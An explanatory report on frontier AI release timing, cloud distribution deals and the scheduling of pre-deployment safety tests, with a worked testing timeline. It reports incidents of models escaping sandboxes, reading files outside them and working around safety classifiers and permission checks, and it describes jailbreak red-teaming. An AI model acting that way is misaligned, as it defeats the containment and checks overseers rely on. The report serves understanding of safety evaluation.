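# Release timing and pre-deployment safety testing of frontier AI models on cloud platforms

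## How a new model gets from training to cloud customers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. The company that trains it, the developer, normally sells it through its own products and through cloud platforms, where businesses already rent computing power and software. Before customers get the model, the developer and often outside testers run a pre-deployment evaluation. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, observe how the model behaves when it works on its own, and try to get past the safeguards that should stop misuse. This testing competes for time with the other work a launch requires.

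Cloud customers now often get a new model on the day it comes out. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Google Cloud announced general availability the same day (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Microsoft had Claude Fable 5.2 on sale on 9 November (Microsoft, 2026), the day Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). One exception was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. Amazon made it generally available on its cloud five days later (Amazon, 2026).

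### The companies and the testers

OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The main cloud platforms for such models are Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud, and Amazon Bedrock, which is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google trains its own frontier models and also sells Anthropic's, while Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A cloud provider may therefore have a stake in the success of a model it is preparing to offer.

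Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company ran most evaluations in-house and that outside testers' findings informed its launch decision. Three external evaluators often appear in system cards. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks without help, including AI research. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its developer. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates them for national-security risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them.

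An outside team can check a safety claim with methods the developer did not use. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, treats this as a distinct purpose of such work. Outside testers can also find problems nobody was looking for. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it publicly.

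### From the training run to general availability

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, and in post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as intended. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and then chooses one to release.

The choice of checkpoint matters because a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Starting with an early checkpoint gives testers more time, but later training may change the model, and some benchmarks are uninformative before fine-tuning. Waiting for the final checkpoint avoids these problems but leaves fewer days for testing. Anthropic took the results in its Fable 5.1 system card from final snapshots unless it noted otherwise. The model's training data runs to June 2026 and the card is dated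 1 September, so Anthropic had roughly three months at most to finish training, test the final snapshots and write the card.

A developer's staff usually use a new model before outside customers can buy it. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within what its users and developer intend, before staff could use it. It then restricted access for an initial period before allowing wider internal use as a coding agent (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Internal use can also reveal behaviour that a test suite may miss, because some behaviour is so rare that it appears only when the model does a great deal of ordinary work. For example, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

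The formal tests follow the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in March 2025. Nine set out when or how often to evaluate models, and eight contained conditions for halting a deployment. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind. The company held that judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

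Along with capability tests, models undergo red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Much of this work is searching for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Red-teamers may be people or other AI systems. OpenAI tested Astra with automated attackers that read the model's answers and changed their approach over several turns. It counted Astra as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts.

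A developer uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse some requests, adds classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers), monitors use, and checks who is behind an account. A release can depend heavily on these layers. Fable and Mythos, for example, are one model with identical weights (the numbers that training produces) and differ only in their safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The time pressure therefore partly affected legitimate users, whose requests a better-tuned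 classifier would have let through. By September, Anthropic had reduced these false alarms in Fable 5.1, compared with Fable 5 at its launch.

The model also has to run on each cloud. The cloud provider can operate the model on its own machines or sell a service that the developer operates. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 both ways, through Bedrock and through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS. Microsoft lists Fable 5.2 as generally available but hosted by Anthropic. Same-day availability can therefore require quite different amounts of engineering from the cloud provider, depending on the arrangement.

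Meanwhile, the developer writes the system card, the document that reports the safety tests. It usually comes out at launch, so a customer who starts on the first day receives the card and the model at the same time. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Developers may also revise a card after launch. OpenAI published Astra's on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month. On 9 September, the day after Astra became generally available on Bedrock, OpenAI expanded its account of what its alignment tests could not establish, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced.

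Access then opens in stages. A limited preview is open only to chosen customers, and general availability extends access to any eligible customer. OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock in limited preview on 28 April 2026, and GPT-5.5 became generally available there in June. The three GPT-5.6 models were generally available on Bedrock from 9 July. Eligibility can depend on further conditions. Fable 5.2 is open to general customers on Microsoft Foundry, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to those who pass Anthropic's verification.

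Developers do not always follow this order strictly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), some apply precautionary safeguards strong enough for the full range of test results they think possible, then continue detailed testing while a limited group uses the model. This saves time and suits risks that grow with the number of users, but it is weaker against sudden, severe harm, which may come without warning.

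### Why businesses buy through a cloud

A business can open an account with the developer and connect its software to the developer's API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model. It can instead use the same model through a cloud provider it already pays.

The second route saves a good deal of administration. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock*, an article on the technology news site InfoQ, reported that more than 100,000 organisations on Bedrock could now use OpenAI's models without a new supplier, billing path or approval process. The price matched OpenAI's own, and the spending counted towards customers' existing spending commitments to AWS. Customers also keep their existing controls, including staff permissions, private network connections, encryption and logs of each request. Some firms choose this route mainly because contracts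 with their own customers name the companies that may process data. Keeping to the listed suppliers "is the way not to get fired and sued", according to an engineering manager at a large enterprise quoted by InfoQ.

These controls determine who can call the model and where the data goes, but they don't test the model. A buyer who trusts the cloud provider's security still depends on the developer's safety work and any checks the provider adds.

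The data rules can also be less favourable than customers expect. AWS presented Bedrock as the route that keeps data within AWS. But according to AWS, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 there had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention of inputs and outputs, as well as human review. Anthropic keeps the data for safety monitoring, so this safeguard conflicted with one of the main reasons for buying through a cloud. Astra on Bedrock, by contrast, requires no data sharing with OpenAI. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which has extra rules on retention, safety review and access wherever it is sold. For this model, AWS (2026) and Anthropic announced a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

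These customers may not be able to buy a model until their cloud provider offers it. OpenAI could not serve them on Bedrock before it revised its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft in spring 2026. A developer that wants to sell to them on launch day has to agree on a date with the cloud provider in advance, possibly before the last test results are in.

### Length of testing and depth of testing

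The evaluation window is the number of days between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release. If METR receives a model on the 1st and the developer releases it on the 15th, METR's window is 14 days. Each tester has its own window for the same launch. The developer's staff have the longest, since they can begin during training.

A window gives only the time available. How deep the testing goes depends also on the number and skill of the staff, on computing power and on the kind of access. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three sorts of capability assessment, and they make very different demands:

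- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that has already passed. It is mostly automated and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment asks whether the model supplies a particular skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique. For a model near a threshold it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the candidate, and longer if the first findings need follow-up.
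- A threat simulation has people or the model act out much of an attack under safe conditions, for example with one group of novices using the model and another using only ordinary online resources. The Forum considers these simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available, and so expensive that developers may not be able to run one for every model.

Two weeks could therefore be enough for several rounds of the first kind, but perhaps not for one complete round of the third. These estimates date from April 2025. Automation has probably shortened some of the work since then, but the models have also changed in a way that tends to make testing take longer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days. A realistic test of a task that takes the model four days will take at least four days, however many staff the tester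 has.

Other tests depend much more on computing power than on time. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt. A red team that makes 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. An automated attacker with enough computing power might make all 3,000 in an afternoon, while a small team working by hand could run out of testing time before reaching that number.

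Access limits what testers can learn, however much effort they put in. Testers who have only the finished product, with its classifiers running, can find out whether the safeguards hold but learn little about the model's underlying capabilities. To measure those, they need a version that does not refuse, which developers call "helpful-only". OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of Astra attacked the model without the production classifiers, so they measured only one layer of the defence. The quality of the test also limits what testers can learn. Anthropic classed one result for Mythos 5.1, on automated influence campaigns, as inconclusive, partly because the model scored so close to the top of the scale that the test was no longer very informative. More days with the same test would not have helped, because a harder test was needed, preferably one built before the testing period began.

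Companies now release new models in quick succession. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later, and launched Fable 5.2 after another 69 days. On Bedrock, GPT-6 Astra followed the GPT-5.6 models by two months. At this pace, testers may have too few days before a launch, or too little staff, computing power or access to use those days well. Anyone judging a launch needs to know both how long the testers had and what they could do in that time.

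## Setting the launch date: contracts, rivals and customer demand

Developers seldom explain how they chose a launch date, but outsiders can see some of the constraints, most of which exist before testers have any results on the new model. A contract may determine which cloud gets the model first, large customers may be waiting for it, and a rival may be about to release a better one.

### The end of Microsoft's exclusive rights

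Until spring 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft kept its models off most other clouds. According to OpenAI, the October 2025 version required any API product that OpenAI developed with another company to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But products other than APIs could run anywhere, and OpenAI could give US national-security customers API access on any cloud. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

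OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI the same day, Microsoft (2026) confirmed that Azure was still the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs. A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests, and most business software calls models this way. Even stateless requests that arose from the work with Amazon would run on Azure. The launch date of a new GPT model hardly mattered to an ordinary Bedrock customer, because the contract kept the model off Bedrock however early OpenAI finished testing it.

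The companies replaced these terms on 27 April. According to the announcement they both published (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, so investors evidently valued the exclusivity. The limited preview on Bedrock opened on 28 April. AWS presumably began preparing it while the old terms still applied, since one day would hardly have been enough.

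One of the new terms requires OpenAI to launch its products on Azure before other clouds, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The announcement doesn't give the length of Azure's head start, which might be zero. Amazon made GPT-5.6 generally available on Bedrock on 9 July, the same day as OpenAI's own broad release, so any head start Azure had for that model must have come that day or during the earlier restricted rollout. GPT-6 Astra reached Bedrock five days after OpenAI released it. The clause could explain that gap, but so could engineering work or the limited access at launch.

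The exception is also hard to interpret. Read literally, it applies only if Microsoft both cannot support a product and chooses not to. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* and W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* (2026) both paraphrased the "and" as "or", which would let Microsoft give up its priority whenever it liked. If Azure were not ready on launch day, Microsoft could let OpenAI launch elsewhere under the looser reading, but under the literal one OpenAI might have to wait for Azure, which would give testers unplanned extra days.

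Microsoft also has some reason not to insist on a long head start. It remains a major shareholder in OpenAI and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. In February, Microsoft said this arrangement had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If that still holds, Microsoft earns money when a customer uses a GPT model on Bedrock.

### What Anthropic owes its cloud providers

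Anthropic sells Claude on all three large clouds, and its known obligations to them are mostly financial. It made a deal with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia on 18 November 2025 that included $30 billion of spending on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and agreements with Google and Amazon followed on 6 and 20 April 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the totals have since grown, with Anthropic's amended share prospectus showing commitments to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the providers deliver it.

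These commitments to buy computing power don't oblige Anthropic to launch anything on a given day, but they make slow sales more expensive. The Amazon commitment runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and averages about $30 million a day, which Anthropic has to get from customers or investors.

Some cloud providers also invest in the developers whose models they offer. By the end of June 2026, Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic, according to Amazon's accounts as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google owned about 14% of the company and had promised up to $40 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Of that, $30 billion depends on milestones, which could affect a launch date if any of them concern revenue or product releases.

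The contract details that matter most in planning a launch are the least public, such as how much notice a cloud provider gets, when it receives the model, whether the developer pays a penalty for delivering late, and whether the developer can postpone after the provider has started its publicity. The announcement of the new Microsoft terms covers none of these. A planner should check the company's own contract for them, and above all for a right to postpone on safety grounds without penalty.

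### Demand on the customer's own cloud

Cloud platforms supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports total revenue of $16.286 billion for the half-year, so about $7.8 billion, or $43 million a day, came through cloud platforms. That amount includes the cloud providers' cut, which Anthropic books as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

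If a release is delayed by two weeks, the developer loses the extra business the new model would have brought in during that time, plus any customers who move to a competitor and stay there. The publicly reported figures don't show how large either loss is. Customers keep paying for the existing model while they wait, so it would be wrong to put the cost of the delay at $600 million.

There is good evidence that customers want models on the cloud they already use. Before OpenAI's models arrived on AWS, AWS head Matt Garman said customers' queries about them were growing rapidly, according to Neowin. Spending on the models counts towards customers' existing AWS commitments, and Oracle's customers got a similar arrangement on 11 June (Tauschek and Wong, 2026, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*). Customers with unspent commitments can therefore try a new model without budgeting more money.

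There is weaker evidence that developers lose customers when a cloud doesn't offer their model. InfoQ quoted a Hacker News commenter who said that having Claude on Bedrock when OpenAI's models were not there was "a huge competitive advantage for Anthropic" among large companies. Another commenter attributed Anthropic's growth partly to OpenAI's ties to Azure. Neither named a company that had switched. The rise in Anthropic's cloud revenue is consistent with their explanations, but Claude was also improving at the time and demand for AI was growing everywhere.

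These accounts also concern an absence of many months rather than a delay of a few days. A business that could not use GPT models on AWS for a year may well have built its software around Claude, but a business that waited five days for Astra had little time to do so. Same-day availability is convenient for customers and good publicity for the cloud provider, but the evidence for demand doesn't show that a developer would lose much by launching on a cloud a week late, or by using that week for testing.

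### Have releases sped up?

The table lists each model that was, at launch, the strongest its developer offered to general customers. It runs to November 2026 for Anthropic, September for OpenAI and February for Google. A model counts as a new generation if its main version number went up, and as a point update otherwise.

| Model | Launch | Days since previous flagship | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
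| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | – | Point update |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | New generation |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | New generation |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Point update |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Point update |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Point update |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Point update |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 (broad release) | 77 | Point update |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | New generation |
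| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | – | Point update |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | New generation |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | Point update |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | Point update |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | Point update |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | Point update |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | Point update |
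| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between 16 Apr and 9 Jun 2026 | Under 54 | Point update |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | Under 54 | New generation |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 (system card) | 84 | Point update |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | Point update |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | – | Point update |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 238 | New generation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | Point update |

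OpenAI's intervals between launches hardly changed, averaging 72 days for the first four and 67 for the last four. Anthropic sped up somewhat. Its first four intervals average 68 days, but between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2 it launched six flagships in 350 days, or one every 58 days. The intervals before and after Opus 4.8 total 54 days, and Anthropic's two latest intervals were longer again. Google's second interval was much shorter than its first, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend.

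The intervals between model generations have shortened more clearly, and over a longer period. OpenAI took 877 days to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 392 from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic took 444 days from Claude 3 to Claude 4 and 383 from Claude 4 to Fable 5. However, version numbers are marketing decisions and only roughly indicate how much a model has changed. GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released at the time, although its name makes it look like a minor update.

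A developer can start testing one model before it releases the previous one, so a 60-day interval between releases may allow more than 60 days of testing, or far fewer if training finishes late. The intervals are a better guide to evaluators' workload than to testing time. Between the start of 2026 and 9 November, the three developers released at least eleven flagships. An external evaluator that wanted to test them all would have faced a new one about every four weeks, while still writing up earlier findings.

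### Whether competition shortens testing

A developer that releases late loses customers and attention to its rivals, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. Each developer therefore has a reason to test a little less than it would if it had no competitors, and the reason gets stronger when a rival is close to launching. Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of this argument, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute.

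Launch dates are weak evidence that competition cuts testing short. Four of the nine OpenAI releases in the table came within a week of an Anthropic release, and each time Anthropic went first, by two to seven days. If the companies had chosen their dates independently, we would expect two or three releases to fall that close together, so four could easily be chance. Even if the clustering is real, a company may simply have held back a finished model until a rival released one, which would not have reduced testing time.

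The best documented effect of competition is on Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced its safety policy with a version that dropped this commitment, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In his view, one company pausing while the others continue does not make the world safer. This is direct evidence that rivals influenced a developer's safety rules, but it doesn't show that Anthropic cut short the tests of any particular model.

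In other cases, the reasons for a launch date have to be inferred. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after calling for a coordinated slowdown of the industry, which Tauschek and Wong took as a sign of the dilemma facing every leading developer. They also pointed to its coming share sale, where having the most capable model would help the valuation. The share sale may also have influenced the timing of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, between filing its prospectus on 26 October and starting to trade on 19 November. But Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Anthropic's previous model, close to its usual interval, so its timing needs no special explanation.

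Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and faster than it could evaluate them (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that testing has already fallen short.

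Developers have also slowed down while rivals were close behind. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after discussions with officials. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6's broad launch. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI still released Astra 16 days after that report. Pausing training delays later models but doesn't necessarily give testers more time with a model that is nearly ready.

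Anthropic's latest delay is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's reasoning. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No particular incident forced the decision. The start of pretraining moved from November to January, and Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree, but it had just raised $81 billion in its share sale, and a smaller developer might find a six-week delay much harder to withstand.

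Amodei answers the race argument by saying that companies can also compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies often then took an interest in the same practices. He adds that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points. This is the company's account of itself, though outsiders can check at least one case, the November delay. Competition for staff may well spread practices that outsiders can see, such as letting evaluators work inside the company. It probably has less effect on how many days a company spends on a test, since few recruits or customers ever learn that number.

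### The case for small, frequent releases

Developers also reply that frequent releases can be safer than rare ones. OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. If a model differs only slightly from one already in use, testers know roughly what to expect, and months of real use have already exposed many of the older model's faults. A relative capability assessment, which takes only days, may then be enough. Frequent releases can also ease deadline pressure, because an improvement that isn't ready for one update can go into the next about two months later, whereas missing a yearly launch is a crisis for the team.

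The reply is sound as long as each step is small, but developers often cannot know that until they have tested the model. Mythos 5.1 was a point update, yet it escaped its sandbox during external testing. Small steps also add up. Suppose a developer runs its full dangerous-capability tests only when a model scores at least 10 points above its predecessor on a benchmark, and each update adds 4 points. After three updates, the model is 12 points above the last fully tested one, but no single update has triggered the tests. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last fully tested one. It then has to schedule time for full testing whenever the total gain reaches 10 points, even for a point update.

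## Scheduling the developer's own safety tests

A developer that tests a new model in full has to fit in at least six kinds of test before launch. Some take a few days given enough computers, while others need volunteers in a laboratory for much longer. Developers seldom publish how long a test took. The Frontier Model Forum gave the most useful general figures in April 2025, but they cover only tests of dangerous capabilities. Planners have to estimate how long safeguard and alignment tests will take from what those tests involve.

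### How long each test takes

The figures below for capability suites and red-teaming follow the Forum's ranges, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Test | Time needed | Which checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability suite | Days | Earlier ones as a warning, then the final one |
| Long agent tasks | At least the length of the longest task, plus scoring | The final one |
| Expert red-teaming | A few days to two weeks, or more after a worrying result | The final one, with its safeguards running |
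| Trials with novices | Too long for most launch schedules | An earlier or comparable model |
| Safeguard tests | Hours or days to replay known attacks, longer to find new ones | Early for classifiers, final for the complete system |
| Alignment tests | Hours or days if automated, longer with human review | One before staff use the model, then the final one |

The Forum's upper range for testing a model close to a danger threshold is two weeks. Testers start with automated tests, move on to manual ones, analyse the results and ask experts to review them. They may then find that the model did badly only because their prompts or tools were poor, and have to try again. This work, known as elicitation, aims to get the model to perform as well as it would for a determined attacker. Because a poorly elicited model looks safe, testers under a deadline can easily cut this work short.

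Anthropic's original safety policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days let its teams refine their elicitation and produced better evaluations. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company then lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A launch date could easily have the same effect as this policy deadline.

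Trials that compare novices with and without the model's help rarely fit into a launch schedule. The Forum suggests running these trials periodically to measure the general level of risk, then applying the result to comparable models. A planner can treat the trials as a separate programme, but someone must still judge whether the new model is comparable to the one in the last trial.

### What has to wait for the final checkpoint

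Staff can do much of the preparation without a model, including working out how an attack might happen, writing test questions, recruiting experts and measuring how well people do on the test tasks. The safeguards team can start building classifiers while the main model is still in training, but red-teamers can't attack the complete product until both are ready.

Some risks require testing well before launch. A model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do harm inside the company, and a model with capabilities that a foreign intelligence service would want could be dangerous if someone stole its weights before launch. According to the Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once many people have access, so developers can leave tests for it until close to release.

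The Forum recommends testing the version that customers will get, or a very similar one. Some developers have tried testing a nearby checkpoint and then using automated measurements to check that later changes stayed within limits. In 2025 the Forum considered these techniques "not yet reliable".

Training usually changes more than the behaviour it is meant to change. A final round of training to stop the model refusing harmless requests may also make it more willing to answer harmful ones, and a round that improves its coding may make it better at hacking. The developer therefore can't assume that a late change will affect only the results of tests related to its purpose.

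Models also change after launch. In the system card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that it was continually revising its models and that its comparison figures for older ones came from recent snapshots. It also promised an updated card for general availability, which it published on 9 July as the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A customer who reads a card months after launch may therefore be using a somewhat different version from the one it describes.

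### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer chooses its release checkpoint on day 0. It needs 3 days for the capability suite, 7 to adapt and test the safeguards, 10 for red-teaming and 3 to write the system card. An outside evaluator needs 14 days. These numbers are illustrative. If the jobs are done one after another, the model launches after 3 + 7 + 10 + 14 + 3 = 37 days.

The outside testers don't need to wait for the safeguards or the red team. If they start on day 3, once the capability suite has shown that the model is working properly, they finish on day 17, while the red team is still at work. The launch date then depends only on the developer's own work, which takes 3 + 7 + 10 + 3 = 23 days.

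On day 12 the training team delivers a better checkpoint, and the developer decides to release that one. The classifiers still work with it, so the developer keeps the safeguards but repeats everything else.

| Job | In series | In parallel | New checkpoint on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability suite | Days 0–3 | Days 0–3 | Days 12–15 |
| Safeguards | Days 3–10 | Days 3–10 | Reused |
| Red-teaming | Days 10–20 | Days 10–20 | Days 15–25 |
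| Outside evaluation | Days 20–34 | Days 3–17 | Days 3–17, with a change of version on day 12 |
| Write-up | Days 34–37 | Days 20–23 | Days 25–28 |
| **Launch** | **Day 37** | **Day 23** | **Day 28** |

The launch slips by five days, but the outside evaluators have spent 9 of their 14 days on a version no customer will use, leaving only 5 for the one that ships. A system card could accurately report a two-week outside evaluation and still mislead readers into thinking the shipped version was tested for that long. The developer can recover most of the lost testing time without delaying the launch further. The write-up doesn't begin until day 25, so outside evaluators who receive the new checkpoint on day 12 could have 13 days with it, provided their staff are free for the extra week.

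The effect on the launch date depends on when the checkpoint changes. If the new checkpoint arrives by day 7, one team can repeat the capability suite while another finishes the safeguards, so red-teaming still starts on day 10 and the launch stays on day 23. Each day of waiting beyond day 7 delays the launch by a day, so a replacement on day 22 moves it to day 38. If the safeguards also need redoing, the replacement on day 12 moves the launch to day 35 instead of day 28. A planner could forbid checkpoint changes after day 7 unless the company agrees to move the launch. Anyone judging a past launch should ask when the developer chose the checkpoint it released.

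This schedule also leaves no time to fix problems that the tests uncover. The Forum advises allowing some flexibility for unexpected findings, since a red team may find a problem on its last day. Retraining the model creates a new checkpoint and means repeating the finished tests, whereas the capability results remain valid after a change to a classifier because the model's weights stay the same. Late in a schedule, a developer therefore has a strong reason to change the classifier even when retraining would be the better fix.

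### When the frameworks require a new assessment

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each allow the developer, under certain conditions, to rely on earlier results instead of repeating every test after a model changes. None of the three sets a minimum number of days for testing.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit rule. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. To check whether a version meets these conditions, staff compare checkpoints after a post-training run, using general benchmarks and sometimes short automated tests for dangerous capabilities. A small group of trusted testers may get a model before the full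 assessment if the company's reviewers accept the risk.

A developer that applied the same test to the replacement on day 12 might avoid the delay. If a quick comparison showed almost no gain in capability, the developer could keep the earlier results and let the red team continue with the new version. The launch would stay on day 23, and the red team would have spent 8 of its 10 days on the model that ships. However, the quick comparison could miss a change in behaviour that general benchmarks don't measure.

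OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and significant changes in how it offers an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. An incremental update is covered only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before deployment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model also needs slower "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside tests. OpenAI adopted this arrangement partly because it was releasing models more often. It also expected most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing of safeguards.

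OpenAI can also save time by assuming that a model has a dangerous capability instead of conducting a long investigation to find out. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, explains that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't prove that a model has it. When OpenAI couldn't rule a capability out, it has sometimes treated the model as having it and applied the stronger safeguards. This approach only works if those safeguards exist.

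OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-6 Astra became urgent less than a month before launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had the highest level of hacking capability in its framework. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI added encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, and paused internal work that didn't comply with its new safeguards until it did. It released the model 27 days after the announcement, and most of that time had to cover both this response and the rest of the testing.

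Anthropic publishes its main risk assessments on a separate timetable from its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models then available to the public. The company must also produce a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that judgment to produce the analysis. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this cycle doesn't match model releases, though he was less worried once he understood that the reports supplement system cards.

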